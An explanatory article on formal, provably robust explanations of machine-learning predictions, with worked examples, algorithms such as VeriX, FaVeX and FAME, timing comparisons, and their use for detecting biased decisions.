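# Using provably robust explanations to find bias, debug models and repair other explanation tools

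## What is a provably robust explanation?

A provably robust explanation of a single output from a machine-learning model consists of a few parts of the input and a proof that the output will stay the same as long as those parts do, even if the rest of the input changes within stated limits. Researchers study these explanations in formal explainable AI, a branch of explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable. Developers can use the proofs to test a model for bias, trace its mistakes and check explanations from less strict tools.

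An example in the documentation of Alibi, an open-source library of explanation tools from the software company Seldon, shows why anyone would want a proof. The model is a classifier, a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, here positive and negative film reviews. The input being explained (the instance) is "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Its features are the individual words, and the prediction, the class the model assigns, is negative. Seldon's developers ran a popular explanation tool called Anchors on this review, and it returned one word, "flashy", which they say "basically guarantees a negative prediction".

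Keeping the word "flashy" doesn't guarantee a negative prediction. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, another copy of the same tutorial, lists some of the altered reviews that the tool tested. One of them keeps "flashy but narratively", "and" and "in style", replaces everything else with placeholders for unknown words, and gets a positive prediction. So the original negative prediction depended at least partly on other words, presumably ones like "vapid" and "opaque", which the explanation leaves out. Excluding this example because nobody writes reviews full of blanks would require a rule for which altered reviews count, and the word "flashy" alone doesn't provide one.

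### What LIME, Anchors and SHAP return

Researchers in this area most often compare their tools with LIME, Anchors and SHAP. All three are heuristic explainers. They estimate an explanation, usually by altering the instance many times and recording the model's predictions, but do not prove that the explanation holds.

LIME (2016) fits a linear model to the predictions for the altered inputs, giving more weight to those close to the original. Its output is a positive or negative coefficient for each word. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by LIME's inventors, describes a weakness of this method. In one of its examples, "This movie is not bad", "not" gets a positive weight, and a reader who applies that to a sentence with "not good" will misjudge the model. The coefficients don't show how well the linear model fits or how far from the original input it still applies.

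Anchors was their remedy. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these words are present, the model predicts this class"; for "This movie is not bad" the words are "not" and "bad". Two numbers describe the rule. Write f for the model, x for the instance, A for the rule and D for the distribution from which the tool draws altered texts z. Then

precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

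coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A

KServe is a platform for running machine-learning models. In an example from its documentation, Anchors explains the prediction for a shortened version of the "flashy" review with the word "exercise", which few people would name as the reason for a verdict on a film. The word was present in about half of the sampled texts (a coverage of 0.5005), and the tool estimated that the prediction never changed among those texts (a precision of 1).

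The tool looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a precision threshold, which is 0.95 in the paper. It cannot compute a rule's true precision for a complex model, so it estimates it from samples and guarantees that precision reaches the threshold with high probability (the experiments allow an error probability of 0.05). This guarantee is statistical, so up to one matching text in twenty may get a different prediction, and the estimate itself may be off. The guarantee also depends on what D tends to produce. In another example from the Alibi documentation, "good" is the anchor for "This is a good book", and the developers add that the placeholders never generate a case like "not good".

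SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature a score that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. The scores come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among the members of a team. A high score for "flashy" would mean that the word mattered, but not necessarily that it was enough to determine the prediction. The usual implementations also only approximate the scores.

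The tools all treat the model as a black box that they can only query. Unless a tool queries every possible input, it can't establish how the model behaves on the rest. In *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, Ignatiev conjectures that heuristic explanations of this kind are inherently open to being incorrect.

### The definition

A formal explanation starts from the question that the "flashy" case left open, which altered inputs count. The answer is the perturbation set B, the set of changed inputs over which the prediction must stay the same. Let M(x) be the model's prediction for the instance x, and let E be some of the features of x. Then E is a robust explanation if

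for every x′ in B that agrees with x on E, M(x′) = M(x).

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially this definition for models that classify text. A counterexample is an input that agrees with E but receives a different prediction. The review full of blanks is a counterexample to "flashy" if B contains it.

The explanation is provably robust when a verifier has proved that the condition holds. A verifier is a program that either proves that no input in a set changes the prediction or returns one that does. It needs a mathematical description of the model's inner workings, not just access to its inputs and outputs. Ignatiev notes that some of the underlying logic programs can write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. The proof covers only the model's behavior, so an explanation can be provably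 robust even when the model misjudges a review.

If E contains every feature, the only input that agrees with E is the instance itself. The full input is therefore always a robust explanation, for any model and any instance, but for the same reason it explains nothing. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) uses a small neural network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the prediction is 1. Fixing only x₁ = 1 leaves the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), which both give 1, so x₁ alone is a robust explanation. Fixing only x₂ = 0 fails, because (0, 0) gives 0.

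An abductive explanation is a robust explanation from which no feature can be dropped. In the example it is {x₁}. It answers "why this prediction?", and researchers also call it a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation. In the conference slides *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) lists the rival names and asks whether the field should stop drawing needlessly fine distinctions between them.

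A contrastive explanation answers "why not another prediction?". It is a set of features Y such that

some x′ in B agrees with x on everything outside Y, and M(x′) ≠ M(x),

where, again, none of the features in Y can be left out. For the little network this is also {x₁}: with x₂ staying at 0, setting x₁ to 0 changes the output.

A prediction can have several abductive explanations of different lengths, so an explanation from which no feature can be dropped is not necessarily the shortest. La Malfa and colleagues therefore assign a cost to every word and look for the robust explanation with the lowest total cost, which they call an optimal robust explanation (ORE). If all words cost the same, the ORE is the robust explanation with the fewest words. Short explanations are easier to read and apply to more inputs, because adding a word to a rule can never raise its coverage. A robust explanation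 has a precision of exactly 1 under any distribution that stays inside B, but an estimated precision of 1, like that of "exercise", does not prove that an explanation is robust.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a toy model that sorts animals, each described by 17 features, into seven classes. It is a boosted tree model, which normally adds up the scores of many small decision trees. Here each class has only one tree, which tests one feature, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The scores below are rounded to four places.

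| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this prediction with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The hair and teeth conditions have no effect because no tree in the model tests for either, and the rule doesn't restrict tail or venom. A toad meets all four conditions, but it has no tail and (in this dataset) no venom, so amphibian scores 0.0079 against −0.0445 for reptile, and the model predicts amphibian.

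The abductive explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues computed has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, zero legs and a tail. These answer every question in the table except the one about venom. Reptile scores either 0.0290 or −0.0445, depending on that answer, and the highest possible score for any other class is mammal's −0.0537. This proves that reptile wins for every combination of the eleven other features. None of the six conditions can be dropped. Without the condition on milk, for instance, a milk-giving animal would score 0.3115 as a mammal.

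The table yields a second abductive explanation, with venom in place of the tail, since a venomous animal scores 0.0290 as a reptile and the amphibian score never exceeds 0.0079. The table also gives the contrastive explanations. Milk alone is one, because changing it is enough for the model to predict mammal. Tail and venom together form another, because both must change before the model predicts amphibian. Each abductive explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Researchers have proved this for classifiers in general, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults in systems, and much of the software relies on it.

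The paper concedes that its explanations can be longer than those of Anchors, and this one has six conditions rather than four. The extra length seems worthwhile in this case.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof about the pit viper covers the whole input space, which includes every combination of feature values, even those of animals that could not exist. This is the strongest guarantee available, but for some models it is too strong to be useful. A neural network for text turns every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the space of all such lists is continuous and huge. Almost any prediction will flip somewhere in that space. An explanation that must hold across all of it usually has to include the entire text, which again makes it useless.

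La Malfa and colleagues therefore limit B to a bounded neighbourhood of the instance. One version, the ε-ball, lets each word's embedding move by at most a distance ε. The other uses the smallest box containing the k word embeddings closest to the original word's, so that the permitted changes bear some relation to actual word replacements. Even with these limits, the shortest robust explanation can be the full text. Under the ε-ball, this is already the case at ε = 0.1 for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings".

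B can also be a finite sample, such as the rows of a dataset. Then a proof needs no special verifier, because one can run the model on every row that agrees with E, but the proof doesn't cover any input outside the sample. This is the weakest of the three ranges, and the Anchors rule for the pit viper fails even here, because the toad that breaks it is in the dataset. Calling an explanation "provably robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which set the proof covers.

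### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work started the field. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed translating a classifier once into a logical form from which a program can extract the explanations for any instance. The translation can take exponential time and memory. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead computed each explanation on demand using abduction, which means finding hypotheses from which an observation follows. Here the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the feature values. The same three researchers later extended the method to boosted trees, in the paper that contains the pit viper example, and used it to check and repair the output of heuristic explainers.

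Darwiche and Hirth added a definition of a biased decision in 2020. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues combined these ideas for neural networks that classify the sentiment of a text. They used the same optimal robust explanations to detect bias, debug misclassifications and repair the output of Anchors.

### Why an unproved explanation is a risk

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that most existing explanation methods are too flawed for high-risk uses like lending, or for safety-critical ones, where a wrong output can injure or kill people, as when a model steers an aircraft on the ground. In their invented example, two friends apply for loans at the same bank. The bank declines one because of his age range, 30–45, and his income range, 50,000–70,000. The other learns that the bank approved her loan for exactly the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev develop the competing method, but their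 point holds regardless, because reasons that fit both an approval and a rejection can't explain either decision.

In a safety-critical system, an engineer who investigates a failure using an explanation that names the wrong features will repair the wrong thing. A reviewer may approve a model that uses a feature it should ignore, because the explanation tool left that feature out after failing to sample the inputs where it matters. If a rule has a precision of 0.95, the model can give a different prediction in about fifty of every thousand cases that match the rule, and the rule doesn't show which ones. Heuristic explainers also need data that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that such data may be unavailable for a deployed model, or may have drifted since training, and an accident is more likely to begin with an unusual input than with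 a typical one.

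## How is one computed, and for how large a model?

The proof about the pit viper took only a few comparisons because each tree in that model tests a single condition. For a realistic model, a program has to choose which features to keep and call a verifier to prove that they are enough. The verifier takes most of the time, so its speed largely determines which models a developer can explain this way.

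### Deleting one feature at a time

The simplest method starts from the full input, which is always a robust explanation, and shrinks it. The program goes through the features and does the following for each:

1. It drops the feature, which can then take any value that the perturbation set allows.
2. It calls the verifier to find out whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction.
3. If the verifier proves that they do, the feature stays out. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the program restores the feature.

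One pass over the features is enough to produce an abductive explanation. If a counterexample led the program to restore a feature, that counterexample still applies at the end, because dropping more features later only enlarges the set of inputs that match the remaining ones. An input with n features therefore takes n calls to the verifier.

Ignatiev and colleagues used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver as the verifier. It either finds values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that there are none. For the amphibian tree, the conditions are "if tail, then the score is −0.0547" and "if no tail, then the score is 0.0079". In a larger model, every path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes such a condition, and the score of a class is the sum of the scores from its trees. The program adds the features it is keeping and the condition that some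 other class scores at least as high as reptile. Any values the solver finds describe a counterexample, and if there are none, the kept features guarantee the prediction.

The trees never test ten of the pit viper's 17 features, including hair, teeth and the animal's name, so the program can drop these without a call. The table goes through the other seven in one possible order. Its middle columns give the lowest score the reptile class can still get and the highest score any other class can get.

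| Feature dropped | Lowest reptile score | Highest other score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feathers | 0.0290 | 0.2853 (bird) | Restore |
| No milk | 0.0290 | over 0.3 (mammal) | Restore |
| Backbone | 0.0290 | 0.1088 (invertebrate) | Restore |
| Venom | −0.0445 | −0.0537 (mammal) | Leave out |
| No fins | −0.0445 | 0.1946 (fish) | Restore |
| Zero legs | −0.0445 | 0.1842 (bug) | Restore |
| Tail | −0.0445 | 0.0079 (amphibian) | Restore |

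This is the explanation that requires a tail and sets no condition on venom. If the program tries to remove the tail condition before the venom condition, it removes the first, has to keep the second, and produces the other explanation.

The order makes no difference to the other five features. Changing any one of them can raise another class's score above 0.0290, and reptile never scores higher than that. This prediction therefore has exactly two abductive explanations, one with these five features plus tail and the other with these five plus venom.

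A developer can influence which features stay in the explanation by choosing the order in which the program tries to remove them, since it is most likely to remove those it tries first. Ignatiev and colleagues' method for repairing heuristic explanations depends on this.

The length of an explanation can vary a lot within one model. For a bear, the same algorithm returns a single condition, milk. A milk-giving animal scores over 0.3 as a mammal, and no other class can score above 0.2853, the maximum for bird, so the bear's other features can't change the prediction.

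### Why abductive and contrastive explanations hit each other

The scores also give all six contrastive explanations for the pit viper. Five are single features (feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs), and the sixth is the pair of tail and venom.

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them, and it is minimal if no element can be removed without missing one of the sets. To hit all six contrastive explanations, a set needs the five single features and either tail or venom, so the minimal hitting sets are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, any one of the five shared features hits both abductive explanations, as do tail and venom together, so the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations are the six contrastive explanations.

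A set of features E is robust exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If E contains nothing from some contrastive explanation Y, then some input that differs from the instance only in Y gets a different prediction. That input agrees with the instance on E, so E is not robust. Conversely, if E is not robust, then some input agrees with the instance on E but gets a different prediction. The features changed in that input include a contrastive explanation, and none of them are in E.

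Researchers call this relationship hitting-set duality. It lets a program use examples of one kind of explanation to find the other.

### Finding the cheapest explanation

A deletion pass can end in a longer explanation than necessary. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, where {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both abductive explanations. A program that tries to drop x₁ first will succeed and return {x₂, x₃}.

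La Malfa and colleagues adapted two algorithms to find an optimal robust explanation, the one with the lowest total cost. The first relies on hitting sets. It keeps a list of the word sets that earlier counterexamples changed, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the cheapest set of words that hits every set on the list (at the start, this is the empty set).
2. Call the verifier to check whether these words guarantee the prediction.
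3. If so, stop. Otherwise add the words changed in the new counterexample to the list.

The first candidate that passes is optimal, because every robust explanation must contain at least one element of each set on the list, and the candidate has the lowest total weight of any set that does.

In the animal model this could take as few as seven calls. If the first counterexample differs from the pit viper only in milk, the next candidate is {milk}. A counterexample that differs only in feathers then leads to {milk, feathers}, and so on, until the pair of tail and venom completes the list and the seventh call succeeds. But the solver may instead return an animal with feathers, milk and six legs. A candidate needs only one of those three features to hit that set, so the counterexample rules out few candidates, and the loop needs many more rounds.

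La Malfa and colleagues found that the loop often failed to finish for their networks, especially with large perturbation sets. They added adversarial attacks, which use the model's gradients to look for small input changes that alter the prediction. Their attacks are sparse, meaning they change as few words as possible, and they produce many counterexamples at once. An attack is much faster than a verifier but can miss counterexamples that exist, so the verifier still has to prove that the final candidate is robust.

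The second algorithm instead searches for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all vary at once without changing the prediction. The remaining words are the lowest-cost explanation. Logicians call this a minimum satisfying assignment because it is the lowest-cost choice of fixed values that makes the statement "the prediction stays the same" true whatever the other values are.

The program picks a word and calls the verifier to check whether it can vary together with the words already freed. If it can, the program frees it and explores which other words it could free too. It then explores the branch where the word stays fixed. It abandons a branch when even freeing all the remaining candidates would not beat the best set found so far, which is why the method is called branch and bound. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of words. La Malfa and colleagues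 reduce it by considering heavily weighted words first and by removing words from a branch once the verifier shows that they can't vary together with those already freed.

The table shows how many seconds both algorithms took on short texts, with a limit of two hours. ε is how far each word's embedding may move.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | With sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
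| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 7,200 | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| "so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!!" | 0.1 | over 7,200 | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | 0.05 | over 7,200 | 159.11 | 930.83 |

La Malfa and colleagues chose these cases to show what the attacks add, so the cases probably overstate the attacks' benefit. Neither algorithm is always faster, and it seems hard to tell in advance which will be faster on a given text. In a separate comparison, running time rose quickly as the perturbation set grew. Branch and bound took about 8 seconds on average at ε = 0.01 and about 2,540 seconds at ε = 0.1, while the hitting-set method went from about 64 seconds to about 3,560. The spread around each average is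 almost as large as the average itself.

### What the shortest explanation costs

Complexity theory explains why finding the shortest explanation takes more computation than finding one that merely has no superfluous features. A deletion pass repeatedly checks whether a counterexample exists. For the models that Ignatiev and colleagues consider, this problem is in NP, the class of problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, and checking it means running the model once. Finding one can still take exponential time in the worst case, but good solvers often avoid the worst case, and the pass needs only one solver call per feature.

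The corresponding question for the shortest explanation is whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. Checking a proposed set requires a search for counterexamples, so running the model once is not enough. Problems of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe to be harder than NP. The hitting-set loop can need exponentially many rounds, each with its own call to the verifier.

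Ignatiev and colleagues measured the difference on boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep. They trained one model on each of five datasets with 9 to 21 features, all about people or loans. On US census data, the deletion method took 0.41 seconds on average to turn an unreliable Anchors explanation into an abductive one, while finding a shortest explanation took 1.58 seconds. The explanations averaged 4.2 and 3.9 features respectively, so the extra time made them only slightly shorter.

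A dataset on German credit applicants, with 21 features, was the hardest of the five. Deletion took 8.26 seconds and gave explanations averaging 9.0 features, while the search for the shortest explanation took 63.02 seconds and brought the average down to 6.3. A loan officer might well prefer to wait a minute for the shorter explanation. For a model with thousands of features, finding the shortest explanation is usually not an option, and most work on larger neural networks computes only explanations from which no feature can be dropped.

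### Which models are within reach

Marques-Silva's slides group models by how hard it is to compute one abductive explanation. For decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, the time grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

A small tree from the slides shows why. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and the instance is (0, 0, 1, 1) with the prediction 1. Only two paths through the tree end in the prediction 0. One requires x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and the other requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 0. Fixing a set of features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction 1 if it blocks both paths. Either x₁ = 0 or x₃ = 1 blocks the first, and only x₄ = 1 blocks the second. The abductive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₄} and {x₃, x₄}. A program can check any set this way by reading through the paths once, without a solver.

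A naive Bayes classifier is easy for a different reason. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so with two classes a program can find the worst case by setting each free feature to its own worst value.

Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, which usually share features. A feature value that is worst in one tree may be harmless in another, so the verifier has to look for combinations of values that are bad across all the trees. The animal model avoids this problem because each of its trees tests a different feature, so its proof fits on a page. The general problem is hard in theory, but Marques-Silva classes both types of model as practical, and the computation times for boosted trees support this.

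In the version of his chart that covers work up to 2022, explanations are both hard in theory and impractical to compute for neural networks and for Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities as a graph. Most progress since then has come from limiting the perturbation set and from faster verifiers.

### Why neural networks are harder

Most of the networks in this research use a simple unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which of the two cases applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are up to 2²⁰ combinations of cases (about a million) for 20 units, and up to 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 units, which is far too many to go through.

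Modern verifiers therefore start with approximate bounds on the network's outputs. If the predicted class still scores highest under these pessimistic bounds, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two, one half for each case of a single unit, then computes tighter bounds for each half and repeats the process. This works well for small networks and small perturbations, but in the worst case it still takes exponential time, and a single explanation can need hundreds of such proofs.

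La Malfa and colleagues kept within these limits by using small networks, with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These networks represent each word by only five numbers. The longest inputs the researchers could explain had 100 words, and the network used for them classified 81% of its test reviews correctly. These are serious restrictions on a language model, even by 2021 standards, but the method would apply to a larger one if the verifier were fast enough.

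Limiting the changes to a fixed distance shortens explanations and also turns each step into a standard question about robustness to small perturbations, for which researchers had already built verifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva developed this connection in 2023, and such explanations are often called distance-restricted. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, later work in this line, including a 2024 paper by Izza and colleagues, saves time by searching for several counterexamples at once.

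### VeriX, VeriX+ and the order of the pixels

VeriX (Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the deletion method to image networks, including one for taxiing aircraft. It treats pixels as the features and tests them one at a time. Its successor, VeriX+ (2024), uses binary search. It tries to free a whole batch of pixels in one call and, if that fails, halves the batch and tries again. For a given order, this gives the same result as testing one pixel at a time, but takes fewer calls when many consecutive pixels in the order are irrelevant.

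The order matters far more for images than for the pit viper, whose two explanations have the same length. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared several orders on a network with 100 ReLU units that classifies traffic signs. With the same network, images and permitted changes, explanations averaged 852 pixels using VeriX's order and only 290 using VeriX+'s. VeriX+ ranks each pixel by how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed. De Palma and colleagues instead rank it by how much of the class's lead over its closest rival would remain, since the verifier has to prove that the class keeps a lead anyway. Their order reduced the average to 287 pixels.

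An image of 1,024 pixels can have one explanation of 290 pixels and another of 852, both with the same guarantee. A developer learns little from the longer one about what the network responds to.

### What happens when the verifier runs out of time

De Palma and colleagues first presented their program, FaVeX, in December 2025. It saves time in three ways. It uses binary search but returns to single pixels when large batches keep failing. It also reuses the way the verifier divided the previous problem, since consecutive calls often differ by only one pixel. Finally, it starts each attack from the input that came closest to succeeding in the previous attack and changes only the newly freed pixels.

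The attack made the largest difference on the small networks. For the traffic signs with the 100-unit network, binary search alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing the divisions reduced this to 275 seconds, the restricted attacks reduced it to 55, and returning to single pixels reduced it to 30.

For larger networks, De Palma and colleagues also changed what the program computes. A verifier for such a network needs a time limit (60 seconds per call in their tests) and often reaches it without an answer. The usual response is to keep the feature being tested in the explanation, which preserves the guarantee but fills the explanation with features that may be irrelevant. FaVeX can instead mark the feature as unknown and let it vary in all later calls. It then reports the unknown features separately from the "counterfactuals", the features for which it found a counterexample.

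Their own small example, a network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements, shows a drawback of the new method. The usual method returns features 6, 7 and 9, having proved that feature 8 can vary without changing the prediction as long as those three stay fixed. The new method returns 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 7 as the only unknown. It keeps feature 8 because its counterexample for that feature also changes feature 7. So a "counterfactual" pixel is one that can help change the prediction when the unknown pixels vary too, and the explanation might hold without it.

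All the results below use the same verifier, so they compare the search methods fairly. MNIST contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs of things such as cats and airplanes, with 1,024 pixels each. The two largest networks are convolutional (CNN), a common design for images. The permitted change applies to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

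| Network and images | ReLU units | Permitted change | Pixels in explanation | One at a time (s) | Binary search (s) | FaVeX (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2, MNIST | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| FC-50x2, MNIST | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
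| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

The rows for the convolutional networks use the version with unknown pixels, and their unit counts are for color images. With the usual method, CNN-7 took about four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph, and the program found no counterexamples, so it could not confirm that any pixel was necessary.

CNN-7 has 17.2 million parameters, a real advance on the networks of 2021. But its developers had trained it to resist small perturbations, which probably makes proofs easier, and its averages come from three images per dataset. The explanations have become very long, partly because larger changes were permitted. They cover 9% of the digit for the smallest network, 58% for CNN-7, and 72% of the photographs. De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterfactual pixels are the informative part. In the digit they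 show, these pixels form a recognizable change of shape, but there are still 207 of them per digit on average.

### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

Boumazouza and colleagues criticize the earlier methods because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, and that is what the explanation is supposed to show. Their program FAME, from March 2026, doesn't need an order for most of its work.

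It would be tempting to test every pixel separately, all at the same time, and free those that pass. The pit viper shows why this fails. Tail and venom each pass on their own, but freeing both allows a different prediction. FAME therefore calculates a bound on their joint effect. Let c be the predicted class and A the set of pixels that the program wants to free. For every other class i, it checks whether

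b_i + (the sum of c_ij over all pixels j in A) ≤ 0.

Here b_i is a pessimistic estimate of how far class i is ahead of class c before any pixel in A changes (a useful estimate is negative), and c_ij is the most that pixel j can add in favor of class i. If the condition holds for every i, all the pixels in A can vary together.

Each rival class thus has a budget of −b_i, and every freed pixel uses up some of it. In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 for class 1 and 20 for class 2. Freeing the first pixel would use 2 of class 1's budget and 8 of class 2's, the second would use 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. FAME finds the largest fraction of any budget that each pixel would use, and starts with the pixel for which this fraction is smallest. That is the third pixel (3/10), followed by the first (8/20), which brings the totals to 5 and 11. The second would raise the total for class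 1 to 12, over the budget, so it stays fixed. Choosing the best set of pixels is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. In the experiments, FAME's simple rule came close to the optimum and ran much faster.

The estimates are loose when many pixels can vary. FAME tightens them by first assuming that only a limited number of pixels change at once, freeing a batch within that limit, and calculating again. At the end it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is always a robust explanation, but it is minimal only with respect to these estimates. An exact verifier might free more pixels, so FAME can pass the result to VeriX+ for a final round.

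The next table compares the three options on small networks, with average pixels and seconds per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
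| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but in their results FAME's explanations are about 6% longer for the fully connected traffic-sign network. The gain in speed is clearer, though none of these times can be compared with those for FaVeX, because the machines, verifiers and permitted changes all differ.

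FAME's most ambitious test used a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this test. One round of FAME's calculation freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated tightening raised this to 476, taking about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The remaining 548 or so pixels, over half the photograph, form the explanation, but there is no proof that all of them are necessary. The paper also reports 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. It doesn't explain why this is lower than 476, which is puzzling because the final stage should only free more pixels.

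Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for a network this complex. That may be true of the ResNet's structure, but the network is small. The layers listed in the paper have a few thousand units in total, compared with 230,000 in CNN-7.

### The distance to deployed models

None of these networks is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Transformers multiply computed values with each other, and verifiers need additional approximations to handle this. Size is an even bigger obstacle. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about ten thousand times as many as CNN-7. It also represents each piece of text by thousands of numbers, while La Malfa and colleagues used five. Since the time for a proof can grow exponentially, faster computers alone won't close this gap.

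If a developer trains a small model to imitate the large one and explains the small model instead, the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for the large model, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out. The developer can also settle for the weaker guarantee over a finite sample of inputs, which needs no verifier.

For tabular data and tree-based models, such as those lenders use, a developer can compute an abductive explanation in seconds and could plausibly produce one for every decision. For an image network the size of CNN-7, one explanation takes more than an hour. That is too slow to explain every decision as the network makes it, but an engineer investigating a few suspicious cases could wait that long.

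## How can it show that a decision is biased?

A decision is biased if it can change when only protected features change. Protected features are those that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's race. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) gave this definition in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* and proved that a decision's abductive explanations show whether it is biased. They call a classifier biased if it can make at least one biased decision, so a biased classifier may still decide most cases without bias.

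### A small lender

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a good credit record (A), and also anyone who has a steady job (B) and is a man (P). Only P is a protected feature. The table covers all eight possible applicants, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| A | B | P | Decision | Abductive explanations | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve | {A} and {B, P} | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve | {A} | No |
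| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Approve | {A} | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve | {B, P} | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Reject | {A, P} | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Reject | {A, B} | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject | {A, B} and {A, P} | No |

Darwiche and Hirth proved that a single decision is biased exactly when every abductive explanation for it contains at least one protected feature. In the first row, the credit record alone guarantees approval, so the applicant's sex can't matter. In the fourth row, the only explanation includes P, and the woman in the fifth row, who has the same job and credit record, is rejected.

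If an explanation contains no protected features, it still applies when only those features change, so the decision stays the same. Conversely, if changing the protected features can never alter the decision, the unprotected features alone guarantee it. Going through the unprotected features one at a time, and removing each one that the guarantee doesn't need, leaves an abductive explanation without protected features.

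By a second theorem, a classifier as a whole is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has an abductive explanation that contains a protected feature. An unbiased decision can therefore reveal that the classifier is biased. The first applicant's second explanation is {B, P}. Since P can't be dropped from it, the model must reject some applicant who has a job, and that applicant must be a woman. If only her sex changes, {B, P} applies and the model approves her. But a biased classifier can also make a decision that shows no sign of bias, as in the third row.

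Darwiche and Hirth illustrate both theorems with a model for college admissions, where coming from a rich hometown is the protected feature. The model admits Scott, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. All four of his explanations include the hometown, so the decision is biased. Robin differs from Scott only in applying for the first time. Two of Robin's five explanations leave out the hometown, so this decision is unbiased, but the other three include it, which proves that the classifier is biased.

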